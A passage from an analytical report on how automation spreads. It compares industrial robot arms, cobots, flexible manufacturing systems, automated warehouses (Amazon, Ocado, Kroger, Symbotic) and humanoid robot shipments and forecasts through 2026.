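| 2029 (forecast) | 806,000 | |

Almost all of the increase in 2025 came from China. Other countries together installed about 247,000 arms in 2024 and 249,000 in 2025. Most of the growth from 2018 to 2024 was also in Asia, where annual installations rose from 284,000 arms to 402,000, while those in Europe and the Americas combined rose from 131,000 to 135,000 (Müller, 2025, *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots*).

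The table's forecasts, from IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, imply growth of about 7.5% a year to 2029. That is slower than in the past decade, even though the IFR expects AI and easier programming to open up new uses. Its forecast of 575,000 arms for 2025 was too low.

The number of robots at work rose by roughly 420,000 in 2025, or 9%, to 5 million. Factories installed 603,000 that year, so about three in ten new robots only made up for ones that had left service. This share is approximate because the federation calculates the number of robots at work instead of counting them.

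Density figures are even less reliable. IFR's *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) put China at 567 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, ahead of Germany and Japan. The federation later cut the figure to 166, 22nd in the world, after China's statistics bureau updated its labour data. ITIF had found that China used 153% more robots in 2017 than its wages predicted. If the same correction applies to that year, China used roughly a quarter fewer than predicted.

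Two industries still take almost half of all new arms.

| Industry | Arms installed in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 128,899 | 24% |
| Cars | 126,088 | 23% |
| Metal and machinery | 88,777 | 16% |
| Plastics and chemicals | 26,491 | 5% |
| Food | 20,792 | 4% |
| All others | 77,752 | 14% |
| Unknown | 73,277 | 14% |

Robot purchases have become slightly less concentrated in the car industry. Carmakers bought 30% of new robot arms in 2018, and the metal and machinery industry has doubled its purchases since then, from about 43,500. But carmakers owned about 1 million robots in 2021, roughly a third of the world total, according to Assembly Magazine.

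### Orders that follow factory projects

In several places, an industry's robot purchases have jumped or collapsed from one year to the next, though they should change gradually if firms added robots one or two at a time. Vietnam's electronics industry installed 7,080 robots in 2017, mostly for a few major projects, and 689 the year after, Evertiq reported. Brazilian carmakers more than tripled their purchases in 2025, to almost 2,100, most likely because of investment by Chinese car companies, the federation thinks. In China, food and drink makers bought 86% more robots in 2024 and 37% fewer in 2025, while purchases by textile firms fell 92%.

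Robot sales also swing with recessions. American shipments rose 111% in 2010 to 14,380, according to the trade association A3, which implies about 6,800 in the recession year of 2009. But a firm can postpone buying a single arm in a recession just as it can postpone a new factory, so the American figures fit either kind of purchase. The swings in Vietnam and Brazil are better evidence that many arms are bought as part of a new factory.

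Some of the largest markets are steadier. South Korea has installed around 31,000 arms a year since 2019. The federation expects the next change there in 2027, when new investments by carmakers take effect.

### How few plants own robots

National totals don't show which plants buy robots. *Robot Adoption at German Plants* (Deng, Plümpe and Stegmaier, 2023) used new plant-level data from 2014 to 2018 and found that robot use was rare, although Germany has one of the highest robot densities in the world. In 2018, only 8.2% of manufacturing plants and 1.6% of all plants used robots, according to a summary on the economics site VoxEU. The plants that used robots were large and together employed 3.2 million workers, about 8% of the German workforce.

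Ownership was even more concentrated among the plants that had robots, where the top 5% of users owned 52% of the stock. The table applies averages from UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, to the earlier example of a $30,000 robot with $90,000 of site work.

| German manufacturing plants with robots | Robots per plant | Installed cost per robot | Saving if the arm's price halves |
|---|---|---|---|
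| Median user | 2 | $75,000 | 20% |
| Top tenth of users (average) | 40 | $32,250 | 47% |
| Top 2% of users (average) | 141 | $30,640 | 49% |

The typical owner would therefore save much less than the largest plants, although the calculation again treats all the robots at a plant as doing the same job. The top tenth of users had about ten times as many robots per worker as the median user, so the number of workers does not explain the difference in ownership.

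The German data also give some support to the small-unit claim. Deng and colleagues found that new adopters contributed substantially to the growth in robot use over those four years, and a median of two means that many plants started small. These plants had not become large users by 2018, though some may have started only recently.

Small plants already used fewer robots per worker than large ones in the 1980s. Tani (1987), in *Enterprise Size and its Impact on Penetration of Industrial Robots*, estimated that Japanese plants with fewer than 300 workers had about a tenth as many robots per worker as larger plants at the end of 1984. The estimate depends on small plants' share of earlier robot purchases, which nobody had recorded. Tani assumed that this share had risen from zero in 1977. If it had been constant, the ratio would be nearly a fifth.

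Tani expected automation to reach smaller firms as prices fell, and attributed much of the gap in robot use between small and large plants to pay. The smallest plants paid workers less than 58% of what the largest did, so a robot saved them less money. A second cause was that large plants could run robots more cheaply, though Tani inferred this without direct data on costs by plant size.

In the earlier example, a robot that saves $40,000 a year in a large plant would save about $23,000 in a plant that paid its workers 58% as much. A single robot costing $120,000 installed would then take a little over five years to pay for itself, compared with just under a year for each of ten robots in the large plant. Lower wages make the payback period 1.7 times as long, and having one robot instead of ten bear the cost of site work makes it 3.1 times as long. If site work cost less, wages would account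 for more of the difference.

### What a cheaper arm changes

Robot arms have become cheaper. Makers sold 422,271 of them for $16.5 billion in 2018, according to IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Industrial Robots* (2019), or about $39,000 each. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* (2026) gives a new sales record of $16.7 billion. Divided by the 2024 total of 542,000 arms, that is about $31,000 each, a 21% drop in six years before adjusting for inflation.

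This price fall is steep for the amount of extra production. Factories installed about 2.9 million arms from 2019 to 2024, on top of the 2.4 million already in use, which is at most 1.1 doublings of cumulative output. The price therefore fell by at least 19% per doubling, about the learning rate that Todd assumes for humanoids. Some of the fall may reflect a shift to smaller or Chinese-made arms. Although the learning rate was similar to solar's, installations grew by only 4% a year, much more slowly than solar, and buyers' total annual spending was almost the same at the end of the period as at the start.

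One reason is that buyers also pay for software and peripherals, which the federation's values leave out. ITIF assumes a total of $250,000 for a robot that replaces one worker on each of two shifts, far more than the trade's rule of thumb would give. On that assumption, a $31,000 arm is about 12% of the investment.

| Country | Yearly pay per worker | Payback at $250,000 | Payback if the arm's price halves | Payback if the whole robot costs $50,000 |
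|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $72,000 | 1.7 years | 1.6 years | 4 months |
| Mexico | $14,000 | 8.9 years | 8.4 years | 1.8 years |
| Philippines | $4,200 | 30 years | 28 years | 6 years |

These payback periods are recalculated from ITIF's inputs, because the inputs do not support its article's figure of under a year for the United States. Most firms want payback in less than four or five years. Mexican firms would meet that test if the whole installation became cheap, but would still miss it by a wide margin if only the arm did. ITIF's $250,000 is an assumption, and a cheaper arm would have a larger effect at the trade's usual ratio.

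The other costs per part also fall with longer production runs. Suppose the programming for a new part and the fixtures that hold it in place cost $10,000. That adds two cents to each part in a run of 500,000, but $20 to each in a run of 500. Car bodies and circuit boards come in long runs, while a workshop that changes products every week has to pay these costs again each time, even if the arm itself is free. A safety fence also costs about the same however much the arm is used.

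Müller, who runs the federation's statistics, similarly describes a shortage of skills. Robots require engineers who understand vision systems and process design, and small and medium-sized firms often lack such engineers. These firms rely on system integrators, the companies that put robot cells together, and Müller writes that integrators are quite often the bottleneck. Tax breaks for robots do little to relieve the shortage because they reach only firms that already see automation as a solution.

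### Collaborative robots

The Unimate could already do both die-casting and welding, and the standard definition, quoted in IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026), calls an industrial robot a "reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". This weakens the reply, open to supporters of general-purpose robots, that these are all limits of machines that do one fixed task. The Unimate's successors are hard to move to a new job mostly because the gripper, the fixtures and the parts feeders suit the old one, and new software for the arm alone would not change that.

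Collaborative robots, or cobots, are a partial test of whether small units spread faster. Makers design them to work near people, often without a fence, and sell them as cheap and easy to program. IFR's *Editorial WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025) calls them a gateway to further automation, because firms learn from the first one and then find other uses. The robot maker FANUC sponsored that editorial.

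Cobots have spread faster than other arms. In 2018, the first year for which the federation counted them separately, fewer than 14,000 were installed, about 3% of all arms installed that year. Inzonex's *State of Industrial Automation & Robotics 2026* (2026), which compiles public figures, puts their share at 10.5% in 2023 and nearly 12% in 2024. About 65,000 cobots were installed in 2024, more than four times as many as in 2018, while installations of all other arms rose by about 17%. Easier installation therefore seems to speed up adoption, though lower prices may have contributed, and the totals do not show whether small firms were the buyers.

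A cobot still needs a gripper that suits the part and a way to feed it parts. It has to move slowly near people, and it may need a fence if it holds a sharp tool or a heavy load. These limits may help explain why growth in cobot installations slowed to about 14% in 2024, compared with an average of 29% a year since 2018.

Humanoid makers produced about 16,000 robots in 2025, close to the number of cobots produced in 2018. If humanoid output grew at the cobots' average rate, it would reach about 57,000 in 2030. IDC forecasts 510,000 for that year, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million. Humanoids could grow faster than cobots did if they need less equipment around them. If they need as much, output will reach those forecasts only if buyers accept the cost of that equipment far more readily than they have for any robot arm since the early 1980s.

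## Whole-plant systems and automated warehouses

To test whether small machines spread faster than large ones, we need a record of how large automation spread. Factories began buying large automation in the 1960s as flexible manufacturing systems, and retailers now buy it as automated warehouses. Flexible manufacturing systems spread slowly, as the claim predicts, but robot arms also spread slowly among large firms. In warehouses, the largest fleet of small robots grew by thousands of machines per building.

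### Flexible manufacturing systems

A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools linked by automatic transport and run by one central computer. Most of the tools are machining centres, which can mill, drill and bore, and change their own cutters. A worker clamps a rough casting to a pallet, a cart takes it to a machining centre, and the computer selects the program for the machine to run. The next pallet can hold a different part. In an ordinary workshop, someone would have to reset several machines between the two parts, which is expensive when batches are small.

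In *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, Tchijov and Sheinin (1988) date the first such system to 1965, at the American aircraft parts maker Sundstrand Aviation, though another source gives 1967. They estimate that about 500 existed worldwide by the end of 1986. Half of those whose industry they could identify made transport equipment, often heavy iron castings such as cylinder blocks and gearboxes.

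More than half of the systems cost $3 million or less, and 97% cost under $20 million. Of the systems with machining centres, 56% had two to four. Only 64 of the 394 systems on record definitely used robots, but Casio, Toshiba and IBM each had a system with 70 or more robots, so some factories were already buying robots in bulk as part of larger projects. Fiat's automated engine plant, the largest investment in the data, cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

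*FMS in Use* (Tchijov, 1989) uses a later version of the same database, with 799 systems, to compare countries. The savings are relative to the conventional equipment each system replaced.

| Country | Average cost of a system | Staff cut by a factor of | Machines cut by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $11.7 million | 4.7 | about 8 |
| Japan | $7.8 million | 6 | 3 to 4 |
| West Germany | $6.5 million | 2.3 to 2.5 | 3 to 4 |
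| United Kingdom | about $3.5 million | 2.3 to 2.5 | 3 to 4 |

These savings are large, and most owners who reported a payback period gave two to four years. But Tchijov and Sheinin warn that firms rarely report their failures, and that many owners had not yet earned their money back, so their payback figures were forecasts.

Owners of expensive systems also tended to run them for more hours a day. Tchijov and Alabian (1988), in *Flexible Manufacturing Systems (FMS)*, found that 74% of the systems costing over $4 million ran three shifts a day, compared with 53% of the cheaper ones. Even so, payback took longer as the cost rose.

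Their data give some support to small units on grounds of profit. The most effective systems cost around $1 million and the least effective cost $3 million to $4 million. One measure was lead time, the time from an order to delivery. For cheap systems, the fitted line is

reduction factor = 6.0 − 1.01 × cost in millions of dollars

and for those above $4 million it is

reduction factor = −0.6 + 0.46 × cost in millions of dollars

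A $1 million system therefore cuts lead time about fivefold, and a more expensive system has to cost about $12 million to match it. The slope for the cheap systems is not statistically significant, so the advantage of the cheapest ones is uncertain. But Japanese makers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since Tchijov reports that they were going back to simpler systems, usually with three or four machining centres.

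### How fast the systems spread

Factories installed about 60 flexible manufacturing systems in 1985. Estimates of the number in use that year range from 350 to 550, so the total grew by 12% to 21%. Over roughly the same period, the number of robots per worker in the six largest economies grew by 47% a year, so by this measure the smaller machines spread much faster.

Robots and flexible systems differed much less in total value than in number. The eight countries in Tani's data had about 99,000 robots in 1984, roughly 200 times the number of flexible systems in the world two years later. At an assumed $50,000 each, those robots would have been worth about $5 billion. At $6.6 million each, the mean of the five national averages that Tchijov gives, 500 flexible systems would have been worth $3.3 billion. Both prices are rough, but counting machines clearly understates flexible systems' share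 of factory investment.

The count also leaves out flexible manufacturing cells, smaller groups of machines that Tchijov and Sheinin tried to exclude from their data. If many factories bought a cell instead of a full system, flexible manufacturing spread further than the count of 500 systems suggests, and in smaller units.

*An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology*, a survey of 253 factories that used flexible manufacturing systems, found rapid exponential growth in Japan, the United States and Western Europe, and suggested that "factory-of-the-future concepts" would soon be widespread. But Tchijov soon saw growth slowing in Japan, where a third of the recorded systems dated from 1980 to 1982, and suggested that the first group of buyers might already have what they needed.

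### Mansfield on robots and flexible systems

Mansfield's 1961 model explains the speed of adoption by profitability and the size of the investment. He later studied both robots and flexible systems. *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield, 1988) summarises the robot study, which was published in full in 1989. He measured how long it took after robots were first used in an industry for half of the major potential users to have at least one. The average was 12 years across ten American industries and eight years across four Japanese ones.

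Robots spread at very different speeds in different industries. Half of the major potential users had robots after one year in the fastest American industry and after 20 in the slowest. In Japan the range was two to 15 years. Every industry could buy much the same machines, so their price can't explain most of this variation. How well robots suited the work, and how much they saved, probably mattered more.

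Numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions, reached half of their potential users in about five years on average. They may not have cost less than a robot. A flexible system with two to four of these tools often cost over $1 million, although that price included the transport system and the computer.

Mansfield found that Japanese firms began using robots faster than American firms only because Japan started later and could learn from American experience. In 1985, Japanese firms that used robots also had between four and eight times as many per employee as their American counterparts. Much of this gap arose because Japanese firms often accepted a return of 20% a year, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. Mansfield estimated that Japanese firms would have used at least 50% fewer robots if they had required the same returns as American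 firms.

A $100,000 installation has to save $20,000 a year to earn a simple return of 20%, and $30,000 to earn 30%. Raising the required return from 20% to 30% therefore has the same effect as making the installation 50% more expensive. If that would have halved the number of robots, buyers were quite sensitive to cost. However, they respond to the cost of the whole installation, and a cheaper robot arm reduces only part of it.

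*The Diffusion of Flexible Manufacturing Systems* (Mansfield, 1993) uses data from about 175 firms in Japan, Western Europe and the United States to test the common claim that American firms were slow to adopt these systems. *New evidence on the economic effects and diffusion of FMS* (Mansfield, 1993) draws on over 200 firms in the same regions. It concludes that the systems often delivered their expected benefits but spread slowly compared with other important industrial innovations of the twentieth century. The return on them was also much lower in the United States than in Japan. Neither abstract gives the size of the investment or the number of years the systems took to reach half of their potential users, so the costs in the table come from Tchijov and Sheinin and from the trade's rule of thumb for robot cells.

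| | Industrial robots | Flexible manufacturing systems |
|---|---|---|
| Firms studied | 100 American, 75 Japanese | about 175 and over 200, in three regions |
| Years to half of major potential users | 12 in the US, 8 in Japan | no figure, but "slow" |
| Profitability | US firms often required 30%, Japanese firms 20% | return much lower in the US than in Japan |
| Typical investment | $130,000 to $200,000 for a cell at today's prices | $3 million or less for over half |

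This is not enough to tell whether robots spread faster than flexible systems at the same level of profit. Mansfield also described the spread of robots in the United States as slow relative to other major innovations, so he judged both technologies slow despite a roughly twentyfold difference in price.

Mansfield's own model, which measures an investment against the buyer's assets, suggests why the price difference may have mattered so little. These surveys mostly covered large firms, and for a company with $1 billion of assets, a $3 million system is only 0.3% of assets. A workshop with $1 million of assets could not have bought the system, but might have been able to buy a single robot cell. Unit size should therefore have the biggest effect on small firms.

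Small firms were slow to buy smaller equipment too. In a survey of north-eastern Japan that Tani cites, only a quarter of workplaces with fewer than 50 workers had any factory automation equipment, while every workplace with more than 1,000 had some. Only 3% of the small workplaces had adopted computer-aided design, compared with 56% of the largest.

Profitability partly explains why American firms held back. Western flexible systems paid back their cost in about 3.5 years on average, a simple return of 29% a year. That would satisfy a Japanese firm that wanted 20% but just miss an American requirement of 30%. American systems also cost much more for the same technical complexity. Tchijov suggests that American buyers usually ordered complete systems, while many users in Europe and Japan developed some of the parts and software themselves. Mowery and Teece (1992), in *The Changing Place of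 Japan in the Global Scientific and Technological Enterprise*, report that Japanese manufacturers were well ahead of American ones in using both robots and flexible systems. Differences between the countries in required returns, costs and engineering skill therefore seem to have affected robots and the larger flexible systems in similar ways.

### Amazon's mobile robots

Warehouses offer a closer comparison because small robots and large systems there do the same job of bringing goods to the people or machines that pack them. The standard example of the small approach is a low wheeled robot that slides under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who no longer has to walk the aisles. Amazon bought Kiva Systems, which developed these robots, for $775 million in 2012.

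| Date | Robots at Amazon | Sites with robots |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2014 | 15,000 | 10 |
| Mid-2022 | 520,000 | |
| Mid-2025 | 1 million | over 300 |

Judging by Amazon's announcements, its robot fleet grew by about 60% a year until 2022 and by about 24% a year over the next three years. The growth of robot arms slowed in the same way after 1985, but Amazon's fleet is already a fifth as large as the world's stock of factory robots. Amazon said in 2025 that robots helped in some way with about three quarters of its deliveries, though the share of the work that robots do may be much smaller.

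Amazon averaged 1,500 robots per robotic site in 2014 and at most about 3,300 in 2025. The number of sites rose 30-fold over that time, so most of the growth in robots came from equipping more buildings, each with a large fleet. These robots need special shelves, fenced floors, picking stations and control software, so adding a single robot to an ordinary warehouse would achieve nothing.

The savings justified the expense. Analysts at Deutsche Bank estimated in 2016 that the robots cut a warehouse's operating costs by about a fifth. Once a design worked, Amazon could also use its own engineers to copy it in other warehouses, without persuading a new customer each time. Few other owners have hundreds of large warehouses to equip.

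After buying Kiva, Amazon stopped selling its robots to other companies, which slowed their spread elsewhere. Quiet Logistics, a warehouse operator that had relied on Kiva, developed its own robots, and that work became Locus Robotics. Locus robots travel through existing aisles and meet workers at the shelves, and customers can rent them and add more for busy seasons. This is much closer to the small-unit ideal than Amazon's fleet because a firm can start with a few robots and return them, although workers still have to pick each item by hand.

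### Ocado, Kroger and Symbotic

Ocado, a British online grocer, sells its warehouse technology to other supermarkets. Its centres store groceries in stacked crates under a metal grid. Hundreds or thousands of robots drive across the top, lift out crates and take them to people or robotic arms that pack the orders. Each robot is small, but a supermarket has to order an entire centre, with the grid, the building and the software.

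One such centre can add a lot of capacity. Ocado designed its centre at Erith, in south-east London, for over 200,000 orders a week, about two thirds of the orders the company was handling when the site opened in 2018. The same concentration makes failures costly, because even though each robot is easy to replace, all of them depend on one building. In February 2019 a fire that started at a robot's charging point destroyed the centre at Andover, which had about a tenth of Ocado's capacity.

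Kroger, one of the largest American supermarket chains, agreed in 2018 to build up to 20 of these centres. The first opened in 2021, and eight were operating by 2025. In November 2025 Kroger said it would close three of them, in Wisconsin, Maryland and Florida, the following January. It expected charges of about $2.6 billion from its review of the network. It then cancelled a planned centre in North Carolina and agreed to pay Ocado $350 million. Kroger decided to fill more online orders from its stores and through delivery companies.

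A large centre loses money when it has too few orders, because most of its costs are fixed. Suppose a centre costs $30 million a year to own and run, and can handle 3 million orders a year. Each order costs $10 if the centre is full and $25 if it runs at 40% of capacity. A chain that packs orders in its existing stores can add staff as orders increase. Kroger's experience supports the argument that large units are riskier, but it doesn't show that a fleet of mobile robots would have made money on the same orders.

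Symbotic, an American company, automates warehouses for large retailers. In its systems, robotic arms take apart incoming pallets, mobile robots store the cases in a dense structure, and other arms build mixed pallets for individual stores. Walmart began using the technology at a distribution centre in Florida in 2017. It ordered systems for 25 regional centres in 2021 and extended the order to all 42 in 2022, with installation expected to take eight years or more.

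Symbotic's revenue grew from $593 million in its 2022 financial year to about $2.25 billion in 2025, or 56% a year. That is more than twice the growth rate of Amazon's robot fleet over almost the same period. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Symbotic's measures yearly sales and Amazon's measures robots in use, and Symbotic started from a much smaller base. But Symbotic's growth shows that large installations can spread quickly when they are profitable and one buyer wants dozens of them.

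Customers order automated warehouses faster than suppliers build them. At the end of its 2025 financial year, Symbotic had about $22.5 billion of orders still to fill, which is ten years of work at that year's revenue. Much of that work depends on a single customer, Walmart. If Walmart changed its mind, Symbotic would be hurt far more than a robot rental company would be by losing one customer.

### Comparing by decision instead of by machine

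Small robots can reach more firms, since many firms with one warehouse can rent five mobile robots and almost none can pay for a Symbotic system. But each decision to adopt a large system affects more work. Walmart's 42 regional centres supply most of its roughly 4,600 American stores, so one contract can change how goods reach all of them. A supplier of small robots would need thousands of customers to affect as much freight, and each would have to test the machines and train its staff.

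All three systems use mobile robots, so the type of machine matters less than how much else the customer has to buy with it. A Locus customer keeps its shelves and aisles, Amazon redesigns a warehouse floor, and customers of Ocado and Symbotic install a structure that fills much of a building. The cost of changing course rises in the same order.

Amazon itself is moving towards larger projects. In 2024 it opened a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, where several types of robot work together to store, sort and move goods, and it expected the design to cut costs by a quarter in peak periods. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that internal documents described plans to copy the design at about 40 sites by the end of 2027, though Amazon said the documents gave an incomplete picture. If the plan goes ahead, the number of robots Amazon adds will depend largely on how quickly it can build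 and refit warehouses.

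## How humanoid robots, robotaxis and AI agents are spreading now

A customer can start with one humanoid, one robotaxi ride or one AI subscription, and use of all three grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. But most humanoids went to laboratories, classrooms and stages, and robotaxis reached only some cities. The number of accounts opened with an AI agent is a poor measure of how much work it does.

### Counting humanoids

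Estimates of humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 to over 40,000. The lowest comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and IDC counted nearly 25,000, as Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. Two Chinese industry bodies give higher figures for Chinese makers alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance says over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), and the Committee of 100 says over 40,000, according to Tao and Zhang (2026) in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*.

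The three research firms also published figures for the two largest makers, AGIBOT and Unitree, which help show where their estimates differ. The "other makers" column is each firm's total minus those two, so it is approximate.

| First half of 2026 | Total | AGIBOT | Unitree | Other makers | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 | 272% |
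| Counterpoint | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 | 5,300 | nearly 300% |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 | 432% |

The firms' figures for Unitree alone differ by 40%. IDC has the lowest Unitree figure but the highest total, because it counts more than twice as many robots from smaller makers as the other two firms do. It probably includes machines that they leave out. The usual borderline case is a robot with two arms on a wheeled base. Unitree leaves these robots out of its own 2025 humanoid total, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

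Counts also depend on whether a robot is counted when it is built, shipped or sold. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖 (2026) in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*. These figures differ by only about 10%, so the choice between them can't explain a twofold gap. 廖 adds that the report behind the 40,000 figure doesn't disclose its method.

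Counting robots that makers use themselves could make a bigger difference. Morgan Stanley leaves these out, along with prototypes and pre-order trials, according to Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026). The carmaker BYD plans to put over 20,000 of its own humanoids into its factories in 2026, according to 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026). If it does, a count that includes internal use would be far higher than one that doesn't.

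Humanoid shipments have kept growing since the summer. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If they grew at a steady rate, shipments rose about 29% a quarter and doubled every eight months. That is slower than the six-month doubling time Denain and Rivière measured for 2022 to 2025, and close to the nine months they assumed for the end of 2027. At the third-quarter pace, manufacturers would ship about 64,000 robots a year, an eighth of the number Denain and Rivière think existing reducer factories could support.

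### Who buys humanoids

Counterpoint Research also breaks down shipments by use.

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data collection and research | over 60% | over 13,000 |
| Service and guidance | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 humanoid robots went to factories and warehouses in six months, while factories were on course to install over 300,000 ordinary robot arms in the same period.

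IDC's breakdown is similar but shows faster change. Laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres took 69% of shipments, down from 83.8% a year earlier. Given IDC's totals, those shares imply that shipments for all other uses rose about tenfold, from fewer than 800 to almost 8,000. This is the best sign so far that demand is moving towards ordinary work, although those uses also include robots in shops and tourism.

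Smart Analytics Global reports that "industrial and commercial" uses made up more than 70% of shipments. That fits Counterpoint's figures only if "commercial" includes many of the robots that Counterpoint classifies under performance, service or data collection.

Unitree relies even less on factory customers. Research and education brought in 73.6% of its humanoid revenue and industry only about 9%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Most of the Unitree humanoids that were put to work guided tours or appeared in brand demonstrations.

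Small units suit shows and laboratories well. A dancing robot needs no gripper, fence or link to a production line, so its installed cost is close to its price. Event organisers can also rent one, and AGIBOT's small X2 is common in China's rental market for performances. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) reports that users' acceptance of leasing and subscriptions doubled in a year. Humanoids have therefore spread first where there was almost nothing to install, which fits both the small-unit case and the installation case.

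Data collection is a more unusual source of demand, because governments and makers buy these robots to gather data that could make robots useful later. A training centre in Cixi, in eastern China, opened in May 2026 with 40 robots, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). Once fully running, it expects to produce a little over 90 hours of effective training a day, or about two and a quarter hours per robot. These purchases will continue only while buyers believe the data will be worth the expense.

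Chinese customers bought about 78% of the world's humanoids by IDC's count and over 85% by Smart Analytics Global's. American makers such as Figure and Tesla shipped a few hundred or fewer each in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). New American rules generally stop new foreign-made models of advanced robots from getting the authorisation they need for import or sale, TechRepublic reports, so a low price won't help the blocked models spread there.

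### Why growth from a small base reveals little

These sales are a poor guide to productive use, because early in an S-curve, sales to a market of 200,000 can look just like sales to a market of a billion.

The market for research and display robots could soon become saturated. The world has roughly 20,000 universities, which would need 200,000 humanoids if each bought ten. If makers sell 60,000 humanoids in 2026, 60% of them (36,000) for research, data collection and shows, and sales for those uses double every year, those sales would total about 250,000 by the end of 2028. Further growth would have to come mostly from customers who want robots to do work.

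### What humanoids get done

Humanoids on trial in factories are mostly slower than people. UBTech, a large Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). UBTech's brand chief said manufacturers are still racing to order the robots for fear of losing out to competitors. A BMW logistics manager said in August that the Figure humanoids on trial in South Carolina were slower than its workers, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

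Humanoid robots have also worked few hours. According to Techstrong's *Bodies, Brains and the Real World* (2026), an earlier Figure model ran for 1,250 hours over about ten months at BMW. That is about three quarters of what one full-time employee would work in that time. Agility's Digit has the longest published record, at over 65,000 hours across all its customers' sites, according to IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*. That is about 33 years of full-time work by one person, ignoring any difference in speed.

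Results are better where the job is narrow and the robot stays at one station. Xinhua reports that a robot called the G2 taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. In another trial, at an electronics maker, it completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours, or one every 12.6 seconds, without an error. These are company figures, and the Chinese press has more reason to publish successes than failures. 潮新闻 reports that companies declined all its journalists' requests to visit factories with humanoids, most often because the robots were back in the laboratory for retuning.

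The business case for robots from Aitu, a garment-equipment company, depends heavily on how many hours they run. In June its chief executive said that its prototypes, which load fabric into sewing machines, worked at 20% to 30% of a person's efficiency. In July the company told Xinhua that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. If a garment worker costs 90,000 yuan a year and the robot works at 25% of that person's speed, it saves 22,500 yuan a year on one shift. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could then cost no more than about 34,000 yuan installed. On three shifts the limit is about 100,000 yuan, which is plausible for a cheap humanoid. Someone would also have to deal with the robot's mistakes. Aitu reports a 97% success rate in separating pieces of fabric, which would mean about 11 failures an hour at one piece every ten seconds.

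Homes are harder still. Figure's latest robots completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, according to Salvador (2026) in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9%, so the data helped a lot, but few people would pay for a robot that leaves almost half its jobs unfinished.

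A cheaper machine can also be a better choice than a humanoid for the same job. According to Carscoops, Ben Armstrong of MIT told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

### Forecasts checked against results

In May 2025 the research firm Interact Analysis expected the humanoid market to reach just over 40,000 units and about $2 billion by 2032, according to The Robot Report's *Despite the hype, Interact Analysis expects humanoid adoption to remain slow* (2025). Counterpoint's total for 2026 had passed 38,000 units by the end of September, so makers will almost certainly reach the 2032 figure six years early. Smart Analytics Global expects 2026 revenue of about $1.6 billion, or about 80% of the 2032 forecast.

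Interact Analysis was cautious because of safety, limited dexterity, cost and doubts about whether the human shape is worth having. Cost fell faster than it expected, but the other three problems remain. It was wrong mainly about who would buy the robots. Sales to factories and warehouses will probably be around 10,000 in 2026, still far below the forecast.

Morgan Stanley has twice raised its forecast for humanoid sales in China in 2026, from 14,000 to 28,000 and then, in June, to 50,000. It attributed the June increase to commercial trials, policy support and more companies planning mass production, according to *China's robot rush* (Chen, 2026). The bank also raised its 2030 forecast from 262,000 to 446,000. The old and new forecasts both imply growth of about 73% to 75% a year between 2026 and 2030, so the bank now expects higher sales throughout but not faster growth. It also expects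 full-size humanoids to be only 30% of the market in 2026, so most of the robots in its forecast are too small for much of the work that adults do.

IDC raised its 2030 forecast from 510,000 to over 750,000 within about five months. These revisions were all upward, but Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 shipments in 2026 looks too high. Counterpoint's total for that year will be about 59,000 if its growth rate holds for the last quarter. The bank's forecast would be right only by a count similar to the Committee of 100's.

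Forecasts of who would buy humanoids have been less accurate than forecasts of how many they would buy. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and carmaking would account for 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics accounted for 18%. By August, the firm expected service and industrial uses to overtake shows, research and data collection in five years. In December, it said industrial uses were still mostly experimental and should expand more noticeably in the first half of 2027.

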